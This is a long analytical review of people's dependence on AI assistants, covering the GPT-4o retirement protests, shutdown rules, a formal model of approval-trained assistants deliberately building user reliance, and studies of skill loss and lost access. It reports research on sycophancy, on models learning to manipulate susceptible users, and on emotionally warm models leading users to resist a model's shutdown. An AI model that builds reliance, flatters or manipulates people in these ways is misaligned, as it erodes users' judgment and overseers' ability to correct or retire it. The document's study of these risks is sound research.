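GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it inside customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to *Retiring GPT-4o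 and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines that people had built around GPT-4o. About 27% described emotional attachment, and 6% expressed both. One person who used the model in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow".

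Switching to a rival company's model did not help people who saw GPT-4o as a particular companion. One had named the companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Lai found few accounts of people moving to another service and many demands that OpenAI change its decision. She explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, in which people unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or complain (voice). Users who thought their companion could exist only on GPT-4o had no exit, so they complained.

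How OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered too. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Because the first group is so small, this is weak evidence at best.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative, which is almost exactly Emerson's condition for dependence, and 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship. Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch.

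Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post, from 381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's, so neither study shows how common such dependence was among ChatGPT's users. Wu also used a language model to classify the posts, and the checks on that classification are still preliminary. On a sample of 200 posts, however, a human researcher agreed well with a group of models about which ones mentioned a lack of alternatives.

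It is also uncertain how much of this was dependence on what the model could do. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that existing research supports treating the reaction as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. But some users complained about capability. One English-language commenter in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, said the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. Attachment to the model and reliance on its capability would both count as dependence in Emerson's sense. Someone who would give up a great deal to keep a companion depends on it, even if another program writes better code.

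### Why the first protest worked and the second did not

The August protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by 190 days. The February protest was larger, at least by the number of posts in Wu's data, but OpenAI still retired the model.

OpenAI's reduced dependence on GPT-4o's users may explain the difference, although those who remained may have needed the model as much as ever. In August, many paying customers still used GPT-4o, and OpenAI said that some of them needed more time to adapt their work. By January, the company said, most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had also made newer models warmer and easier to customize.

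The 0.1% figure probably understates how attached people were. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers. If the figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, many of those users could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even so, the retirement shows that a provider can withdraw a model even when a small group strongly depends on it.

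This was also a mild test, because ChatGPT kept running and users could move to a newer model on the same day. People who lost every assistant they relied on at work would have much more reason to object, and so would their employers.

The case matters for safety because people valued some of the features that OpenAI wanted to change. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and it later presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without any plan on the model's part, because people become attached to a system that responds to them warmly and then defend it.

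### What a shutdown rule can achieve

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its AI models to accept shutdown. The 37-page draft should guide the company's model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing industry concern about keeping control of future systems.

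If models reliably followed this rule, it would solve the problem in Proposition 10. A robot that had to accept a pause could not disable the button, however large the gap became. But the rule would not change the gap, so people would still have to decide whether they could cope with the consequences of pressing the button.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant is leaking private data, and that a leak would cause a loss of 40, so the expected loss is 4. If the user's dependence is 3, as in the earlier example, the user loses 3 by stopping the assistant, so stopping it is worthwhile. If the user's alternatives have declined and dependence is 8, the user loses 8 by stopping it and will probably let it continue, even though it would have obeyed an order to stop in both cases.

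*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be sufficient. The paper doesn't treat delegation alone as a permanent loss of control, because people may keep the right to decide, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A shutdown rule mainly protects the right to decide. It may have little practical value to a hospital where nobody can still schedule operations without the assistant.

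A provider that can stop the model at any time has the discretion a supplier needs to turn customers' dependence into power. The rule helps protect people from a model that resists them, but it also preserves the provider's ability to cut them off. That isn't a good reason to reject the rule, since a model that nobody can stop would be worse, but the rule can't replace rules about how providers may withdraw their models.

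Notice periods and continued access to old models can make a shutdown easier on users. Lai suggests archives, optional access to older models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. These measures suit a planned retirement like GPT-4o's, which came with about two weeks' notice. They are much less useful when a model turns out to be dangerous and has to stop that day, because continued access would prolong the danger. Users then need another way of doing the work that is ready before the shutdown.

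## How reliance grows when approval is rewarded

How hard a sudden shutdown hits users depends partly on how much they have come to lean on the assistant, and its training can affect that. Developers mostly train today's assistants on approval, at least in part, and not on a formal measure of people's power. The score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict how people would rate or compare answers. Developers now also use examples generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

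*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Adam Oberman, 2026) shows how rewarding an assistant for approval could favor building the user's reliance on it if the relationship lasts long enough, even though nobody in this process scores that reliance.

### Reliance as an investment

Oberman's model follows one person and an AI that can only give advice. Each round, the AI sends a message and the person acts. Reliance, written ε, is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. At ε = 0.2, the person does what the message recommends a fifth of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next by

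ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

The first term is the old reliance after a fraction δ of it has faded. The second is the reliance added by the latest message. A message builds reliance with strength η, but only in the share of behavior that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, reliance rises to 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27. If the AI kept sending such messages, reliance would level off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

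The AI can send either a plain answer, which is as helpful as possible and adds no reliance, or a reliance-building message, which is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. The lost usefulness lowers approval by c that round. Oberman also adds a bonus of αε to approval, assuming that people who already defer to the AI second-guess its answers less and rate them higher.

A reliance-building message therefore works like an investment. The AI loses c once, but the message adds η(1 − ε) to reliance, which raises approval by αη(1 − ε) in the next round and by a little less in each later round as the added reliance fades. Oberman discounts later approval by a factor γ per round, much as Heitzig and Potham discount goals that take longer to reach. Added up over an endless relationship, the return is

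γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

For a person who starts with no reliance, the return equals the cost c when γ is

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

If γ is at or below this threshold, an AI that maximizes approval does best by always giving plain answers. If γ is above it, the AI does better by building reliance, at least at the beginning. The threshold is higher when building reliance lowers approval more or reliance fades faster, and lower when messages build reliance more strongly or reliance adds more to approval.

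Economists have studied similar investments, such as when a firm charges a low price to attract customers who may find it hard to switch, then raises the price once they have settled in. Oberman also compares the model with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of addiction, in which a consumer's past consumption increases later consumption. The consumer does the planning in that theory, and impatience encourages addiction, whereas in Oberman's model the adviser does the planning and its patience encourages reliance.

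### The fifteen-round limit

In the paper's main example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which means reliance never fades. The threshold γ* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. The first reliance-building message loses 0.1 and gains only 0.09 if γ = 0.9, but it gains 0.19 if γ = 0.95.

Each further message returns less because the user has less independent behavior left to change. At γ = 0.95, the return falls to 0.1 once reliance reaches about 0.47. This takes 64 messages, after which the AI stops investing in reliance and gives only plain answers. Someone who started checking the answers in round 65 would find nothing wrong with them, although the user would still be following the AI's advice 47% of the time.

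The relationship must also last more than 15 rounds for the gains from building reliance to exceed the cost. In a 15-round relationship, a message in the first round can earn approval in 14 later rounds, and the discounted gains add up to 0.097. With 16 rounds they reach 0.102, just above the cost.

The formulas give these results for other discount factors:

| γ | Return on the first message | Reliance when building stops | Messages needed | Shortest relationship in which building pays |
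|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | never starts | none | none |
| 0.92 | 0.115 | 13% | 14 | 26 rounds |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 47% | 64 | 16 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 90% | 229 | 12 rounds |

Nobody has measured these parameters for a real assistant, and small changes in them can change the outcome. If 5% of reliance faded each round, the threshold for γ would rise to 0.952, and an AI with γ = 0.95 would never build reliance.

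### What a cap and a reset can do

Oberman considers two safeguards that operate outside the conversation. A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever the AI says, and a reset returns reliance to its starting level at regular intervals.

In the example, the person acting alone would always choose a hard but worthwhile task worth 1 per round. In both kinds of message, the AI recommends an easier task worth 0. At ε = 0.47, the person gets only 0.53 per round on average. Capping ε at 0.2 would guarantee an average of at least 0.8, but the AI would still gain approval by building reliance up to the cap.

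A cap on reliance protects much less when actions have lasting consequences. Suppose following the advice even once would lose a person's savings for good. With reliance at a cap of 10%, the chance that the savings survive 20 rounds is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Oberman's general limit on the loss is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ, or 5% when γ is 0.95.

In the example, resetting reliance to zero every 15 rounds removes the AI's incentive to build it, because the loss from the first message can't be recovered before the next reset. But the right interval depends on how quickly reliance grows. If η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, 14 messages could raise reliance to 77%, and the reset would have to come every two rounds to remove the incentive.

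Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the user still remembers earlier conversations, and someone who has got used to accepting the assistant's advice may accept it just as readily in a new one. The model allows for some reliance after a reset, but only at a fixed level that earlier messages cannot raise. If they can raise it, building reliance in one conversation still increases approval in later ones, and the incentive to build it disappears only if the training ignores that later approval.

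Neither safeguard reverses what the person has already done on bad advice. The savings stay lost even if reliance later falls to zero.

Capping reliance and resetting memory both make a good assistant less useful. Suppose the assistant's advice is right 95% of the time and the user alone is right 80% of the time. At 47% reliance, the user is right about 87% of the time, and a 20% cap would reduce this to 83%. Resets erase things users want an assistant to remember, such as a preference for concise answers or a project's conventions (*The Memory Trap*, 2026). However, *The Memory Trap* also finds that memory can distort an assistant's judgment. Memories from users seeking emotional support raised one model's preference for the user's weaker poems from 21% to 55%, so a reset may sometimes improve the answers.

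Resets also reduce dependence in Emerson's sense, but by making the assistant less useful. If losing its memory reduces an assistant's value to a user from 10 to 8 and the best alternative stays at 7, the user's dependence falls from 3 to 1.

### How realistic the assumptions are

A single number for reliance doesn't show how people rely on an assistant or on which subjects. *RelianceScope* (2026), a framework for studying students who use chatbots, distinguishes nine patterns by how actively students ask for help and how actively they use the response. One student might copy a solution, while another asks for a list of steps and works through each one alone. It is hard to say what ε should be for the second student. Reliance also varies by subject, so a person could stay within a cap on average while following every piece of financial advice the assistant gives.

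The approval bonus for reliance is also an assumption. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they risked handing over their judgment, but this doesn't establish that reliance raised the ratings.

The cost c may be the most doubtful part of the model, and removing it makes the problem worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants read replies to invented disputes in one experiment, and in the other they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. In both, they rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than replies that did not simply take their side. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the three experiments with 2,405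 people reported in the later *Science* version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), even one interaction with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

If flattery builds reliance and wins approval immediately, c is negative. There is then no initial loss to recover, so the threshold disappears and a 15-round limit achieves nothing. This may apply mainly to personal advice, where people enjoy hearing that they are right. A programmer whose code still fails probably won't be as pleased by a compliment. Measuring ε would also require observing what people do over time, because trust after a single conversation is not the same thing.

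Oberman also assumes that reliance doesn't respond to the quality of the advice, because he wants results that hold in the worst case. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports initial evidence that people who learn whether the answers were right can adjust their reliance to the assistant's accuracy within a few rounds. According to the paper, this is likely to be harder without such feedback, which may never come in interpersonal or political matters. The assumption is therefore more plausible for someone asking whether to leave a partner than for someone asking for driving directions.

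In the model, a person who doesn't follow the advice acts as if they had not read it. But real people can learn from advice they don't follow. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman's calculation can overstate the loss for such a driver, who has everything the person in the model has, plus extra information.

Finally, the person's own ability never declines in the model. Oberman acknowledges that disuse can reduce it, and that neither a cap nor a reset would prevent this. In his opening example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The model captures the lost habit of checking, but not the lost ability to find the way. If a person's unaided payoff had fallen from 1 to 0.6, a reset would restore their independence but leave that payoff at 0.6.

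### Following advice and lacking alternatives

Reliance in Oberman's sense differs from dependence in Emerson's. A driver may follow a navigation app at every turn, so that ε is close to 1, but hardly depend on its provider because the phone has four other apps that are just as good. The driver would switch if the provider introduced a fee. A programmer may reject most of an assistant's suggestions, so that ε is low, but still depend on it heavily because no other tool can interpret the company's old code.

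Unlike the programmer's provider, the driver's provider can't raise the price, but it can send the driver past a particular shop, and the driver may never notice. This is closer to Baldwin's example of turning up the heating than to an exchange, since the provider neither offers nor threatens anything. Alternatives help only if the driver sees a reason to use them. Even switching may not reduce ε, because the driver could obey the new app just as readily.

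In both accounts, power can exist without anyone using it. If the AI in Oberman's example always recommended the worthwhile task, the person would lose nothing. But at 47% reliance, they could still guarantee themselves only 0.53 per round if the advice changed. Oberman connects this with freedom as non-domination, which concerns what others could do to a person as well as what they do.

Reliance can also lead to dependence. A driver who stops finding their own way may come to need a navigation app, though not necessarily the one they use now. Sharma and colleagues' scale for "reliance and dependency" is closer to Emerson's concept because it measures whether users can function without the AI, rather than how much of its advice they follow.

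### Whether training on approval builds reliance

Some experiments, including those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measure how far people rely on an AI model's advice. Three other studies test Oberman's model only indirectly, because they didn't measure reliance. Two of them recorded reactions to, and use of, models that Meta trained to please its users, and the third, by Sharma and colleagues, examined the content of replies.

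Training usually optimizes for the short term. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that ratings typically cover a single session and favor whatever feels supportive at that moment. In Oberman's terms, γ is then probably too low for training to favor sacrificing approval now to build reliance. This is reassuring only if building reliance requires sacrificing approval, and the flattery experiments suggest that it often doesn't.

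A company can also favor habits that take days to form, even if no single training step does, by selecting models based on longer user tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reinforcement learning scored only the next reply, but the developers also compared versions and training methods in seven-day tests on real users. Seven of the eight versions released publicly increased use. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. More use doesn't necessarily mean more reliance, though, because someone can chat with a character for hours without following any of its advice.

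Rewarding approval can work against continued use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama model to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of replies. The version with the most weight on these reactions received 28% more of them in a live test, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where one might expect reliance to grow. But the model also asked about half as many follow-up questions and included "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the training favored goodbyes, which would not obviously make users more reliant on the assistant.

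Sharma and colleagues directly tested a standard reward model using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as a moral verdict when the AI could have asked what the user valued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers selected the ones the reward model scored highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that selecting from more replies favors the reward model's preferences more strongly, but here it barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did little to encourage or discourage replies that take over people's judgment. The result covers only single replies, classified by a somewhat unreliable AI grader, so it can't rule out a gradual effect over a long relationship.

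An average can also hide what happens to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behaved normally with the rest. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so this didn't require a long relationship. In the simulated therapy sessions, the susceptible users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or already too dependent on the chatbot, so the model could gain approval by exploiting reliance it hadn't created.

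## Evidence that people depend on AI assistants

Many people already rely on AI assistants. It is harder to say how much they depend on them, because researchers have measured different things as dependence. Some count how often people use an assistant. Others look at how much of their judgment people hand over to it, or test what people can still do without it. Only a few studies measure what people lose when their access ends. This last measure is the closest to dependence in Emerson's sense, because it compares the assistant with the person's best alternative.

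### What people say in their conversations

Sharma and colleagues conducted the largest study of how much people feel they need an assistant. They examined about 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of the AI company Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest on several four-level scales.

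One scale covers "reliance and dependency". The frequencies below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Level | What the conversation suggests | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI is one resource among many, and the user copes normally without it | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | The user checks with AI out of habit or feels uncomfortable without it, but still copes | 1 in 150 |
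| Moderate | The user has difficulty coping without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user cannot function without AI | 1 in 2,500 |

In one group of severe cases, people consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about reaching their message limit.

The scale mixes Emerson's two determinants, since people may find it hard to cope without AI because they value it highly or because they have nobody else to ask. Sharma and colleagues looked at other sources of support in the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. Most of these users had some human support but used AI to fill the gaps. About a quarter either lacked other support or had rejected it.

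These rates count conversations, so they don't show how many people are dependent. Someone who consults Claude compulsively may account for dozens of conversations a week. But the grading can only detect what users reveal. A programmer who could no longer do the job without Claude would have little reason to mention it while asking for help with a bug, and the first model probably removed many such conversations. Software development makes up about 40% of use, so the study is much better at finding people who depend on AI in their private lives than people who need it at work.

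The grading is also uncertain. Over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs that people might be losing their own judgment became more common, as did conditions that tend to accompany this, including reliance. The increase was sharpest around June 2025. But people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have sent fewer ratings about basic failures as models improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not separate these explanations,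 so the increase is weak evidence that dependence grew.

Users tended to rate conversations favorably when they risked handing over their judgment to Claude. But ratings fell below average when a user seemed to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave favorable ratings.

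Anthropic employed two of the four researchers, including the lead author, and supplied both the conversations and the models that graded them. The team published its grading instructions so that others can apply them to other assistants, but outsiders can't easily check the results on the original conversations.

Sharma and colleagues don't automatically count a lost skill as disempowerment. In their example, someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. That seems right as a judgment about harm, but by Emerson's definition this person has become more dependent on GPS, because they have lost an alternative to it.

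### What people can do without the AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss among experienced workers comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their four centers had introduced AI software that points out possible growths during the examination. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they did 648 examinations without the software and found at least one adenoma in 145 of them, or 22.4%.

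The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills after using AI. It treats that study's result as an early signal because the doctors were not randomly assigned. The patients and the season may also have differed between the two periods the study compared.

If the decline is real, the doctors lost an alternative without anyone intending it. Suppose they find adenomas in 32% of examinations with the software, both before and after the decline. The gap between their assisted and unassisted performance would then grow from 3.6 percentage points to 9.6, even though the software has not improved and its maker has not discouraged anyone from practicing. The hospital can still buy similar software elsewhere, so the doctors have come to depend more on having some such program than on this particular one.

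Learning with AI may have a different effect from adopting it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software performed better in their later independent examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, so one or two talented ones could explain the difference.

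Randomized trials avoid the problem of changing patients, although most of them last minutes rather than months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with a total of 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The chatbot group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the other group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

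This first trial excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying, so more weak solvers probably stayed in that group. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the chatbot appeared. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in problems skipped was no longer statistically significant.

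In the second trial, the researchers also asked people how they had used the chatbot. The table gives their results on the last three problems, which everyone did alone.

| Group | People | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Chatbot, mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Chatbot, for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Chatbot available but not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |

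People chose how to use the chatbot, so some of these differences may reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had performed similarly in the opening test. It is still plausible that copying answers caused the harm, because people who copied had practiced less than everyone else. The problems they skipped also matter, because Emerson considers how hard an alternative is to use. A person who could solve a problem but can no longer face trying has a worse alternative than before.

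Studies of students have found similar results. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterward without it. A version designed as a tutor partly avoided this. They also cite Barcaui's finding that undergraduates did worse after AI-assisted coursework and that the effect lasted.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a programming library, a collection of ready-made code, that was new to them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that developers randomly given access to AI learned the library less well. They hadn't lost a skill, since they never had it, but they ended up less able to do without the AI than they could have been. The same paper cautions that these short experiments don't establish durable skill loss, and mentions a 2024 study by Karny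 and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time but had no detectable effect on their skill later.

People who judge their ability by their assisted work may overestimate what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, and then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 among those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI didn't necessarily cause this gap. But people consistently performed better with the AI than they later did without it, so an employer who saw only the assisted work would also overestimate what they could do alone.

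### When a whole country or market loses access

Experiments on skill show how good one alternative to an assistant is, but not what people would lose by having to use it. To study that loss, researchers have looked for occasions when many people lost an assistant at once. The protests over GPT-4o showed that some users valued it highly, but they didn't show how losing it affected anyone's work.

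In 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal, using the activity of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Losing ChatGPT reduced the Italians' productivity by 6.4%, measured by how many projects they started and how many code changes they made or proposed. Less experienced developers lost the most productivity.

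An earlier study of the same ban reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced users in Italy produced more and better work after losing access to ChatGPT. Experienced users became less productive on routine tasks.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The earlier study compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it, whereas Bonabi and colleagues followed developers from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Software projects take weeks, so the longer period probably gives a better measure of the effect of going without ChatGPT, though it also leaves more time for something else to affect one country and not the others. Even if the 6.4% figure is right,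 it applies to the ChatGPT of 2023, which could do much less of a programmer's work than today's assistants.

The ban also complicates the evidence on skill. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% while they had no access to ChatGPT, so it had apparently been helping them try new ones. This doesn't show that they could have written code in those languages alone. Their unassisted ability may have been growing, or their work may have spread into areas where they needed help.

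Shorter interruptions have also had visible effects. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that trading in American stocks declined during ChatGPT outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume was roughly 10% below average during the outages. The decline began about 30 minutes into an outage and was larger for companies with fresh news, which suggests that investors had been using ChatGPT to digest information before deciding what to do.

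This is good evidence that many investors used ChatGPT in their work, but it shows little about how much they needed it. An investor who waited two hours for the service to return may have lost nothing by waiting, and some may even have avoided a bad trade.

### When one model disappears and another remains

On June 12, 2026, the US government banned access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under its export controls. For the 19 days the ban lasted, users lost an excellent model but still had a very good one. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 users of the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80% on a well-known test of programming ability, about 11 points more than Opus 4.8.

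The developers switched almost immediately. Among the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that they made with Claude, the share that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, while about three-quarters named Opus 4.8. The share of pull requests added to the project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (with an uncertainty range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher). Developers opened about as many pull requests during the ban as before it. When Fable 5 came back, only 27% of their pull requests named it.

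Losing Fable 5 therefore seems to have harmed these developers very little, as Emerson would predict when the best alternative is nearly as good. But the model had been on sale for only three days before the ban, so nobody had time to come to rely on it. Developers approved 95% of a sample of these changes themselves, and almost all their changes went through anyway, so the measure could easily have missed extra effort or worse code. And since Opus 4.8 comes from the same company, the case shows little about how much they depended on Anthropic.

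Governments cut off people's access in Italy and in the Fable 5 case, while the ChatGPT outages were technical failures. No provider used the interruption to demand anything from its users, so these studies can help estimate how much power a provider might have, but they don't show a provider using it.

### Volunteers who give up every assistant

The alternatives for people who lose all their assistants are doing the work themselves and getting help from other people. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to work for four days without any chatbot and keep a diary.

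Some tasks took longer than the participants expected, and some participants worked overtime. Others put tasks off until the study ended or accepted lower standards. One, for example, sent a professor emails in imperfect English. They could have asked people for help but often didn't want to be a burden, and they had come to find ordinary web searches laborious. When they did ask someone, a few found the answer more useful than a chatbot's. Several also understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

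These diaries describe the disruption of losing access more directly than most of the evidence does, because they record what people did instead. Oh and colleagues argue that the disruption occurred because people had organized their work around instant help, and they don't interpret it as a sign of lost skills. People may struggle without help they had planned around even if they can still do the work themselves. With ten participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how common these problems are, and four days is too short for people to rebuild old habits or find new sources of help.

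Frequency of use was a poor guide to dependence in this small group. Oh and colleagues selected participants partly with a questionnaire, scored from 6 to 36, about how much they needed chatbots for practical tasks. A content creator who used chatbots more than 20 times a day scored 16, the lowest in the group, while an English teacher who used them 6 to 10 times a day scored 26.

### Developers who would not work without AI

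METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found signs of dependence while measuring how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It paid 57 of them to work on their own projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Another compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

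A developer's refusal to take part indicates how much money access to AI is worth to them. The study paid $50 an hour whether or not AI was allowed, so a developer who turned it down gave up roughly $100 for each hour of working without AI. This figure is approximate because some developers may also have disliked having to record their time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in its previous study, which probably put off some developers who would have tolerated a few hours without AI for more money. METR thinks the main reason for the refusals is that developers now value AI more, and that the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks.

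The earlier study, from the first half of 2025, found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. METR believes that newer tools probably save time. It now estimates a time saving of 18% for the developers who returned and 4% for new recruits, though both estimates are compatible with no saving. A developer who finds programming by hand unbearable can still depend on an assistant that saves no time.

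Other studies that require people to give up AI share METR's difficulty, because those who would lose the most are the least likely to volunteer. A student in the Korean diary study said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Such studies probably underestimate how much the most dependent people would lose.

### Measuring the ability people keep

An employer could avoid some of this selection by testing everyone regularly with the assistant switched off. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose such tests and a simple measure of the result, which they call the human cognitive drift rate:

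drift = (later unassisted score − earlier unassisted score) / time between the tests

Negative drift means that people are getting worse at working without AI. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points between two three-month periods whose midpoints were about three months apart, so their drift was about −2 points a month. Nobody knows whether it continued at that rate.

Di Santi and Florida also propose a "dependency ratio", which divides the AI's score when it works alone by the score of the person and the AI together. This ratio can miss dependence completely because it leaves out how well the person does alone. Suppose an AI gets 80% of answers right alone, and two accountants each get 90% right with its help. The ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, for both. But if one would get 85% right without the AI and the other only 30%, the first would lose 5 points by giving it up and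 the second would lose 60.

So far, Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only on simulated people. A test of real workers would need to compare their scores with and without assistance on the same kind of task, repeatedly over months. It would also need to record how long people took and which tasks they gave up on, because someone who needs a long, unpleasant struggle to get the right answer still has the skill but may pay a lot to avoid using it.

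## Who gains the power, and when dependence gives none

A person who would lose a lot without an assistant depends on it, but the worry that an empowering assistant ends up taking control away from its users requires more than that. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The assistant increases the user's control over what happens.
2. The user comes to depend on the assistant.
3. The user's dependence gives power to whoever the user depends on.
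4. That power reduces the user's control.

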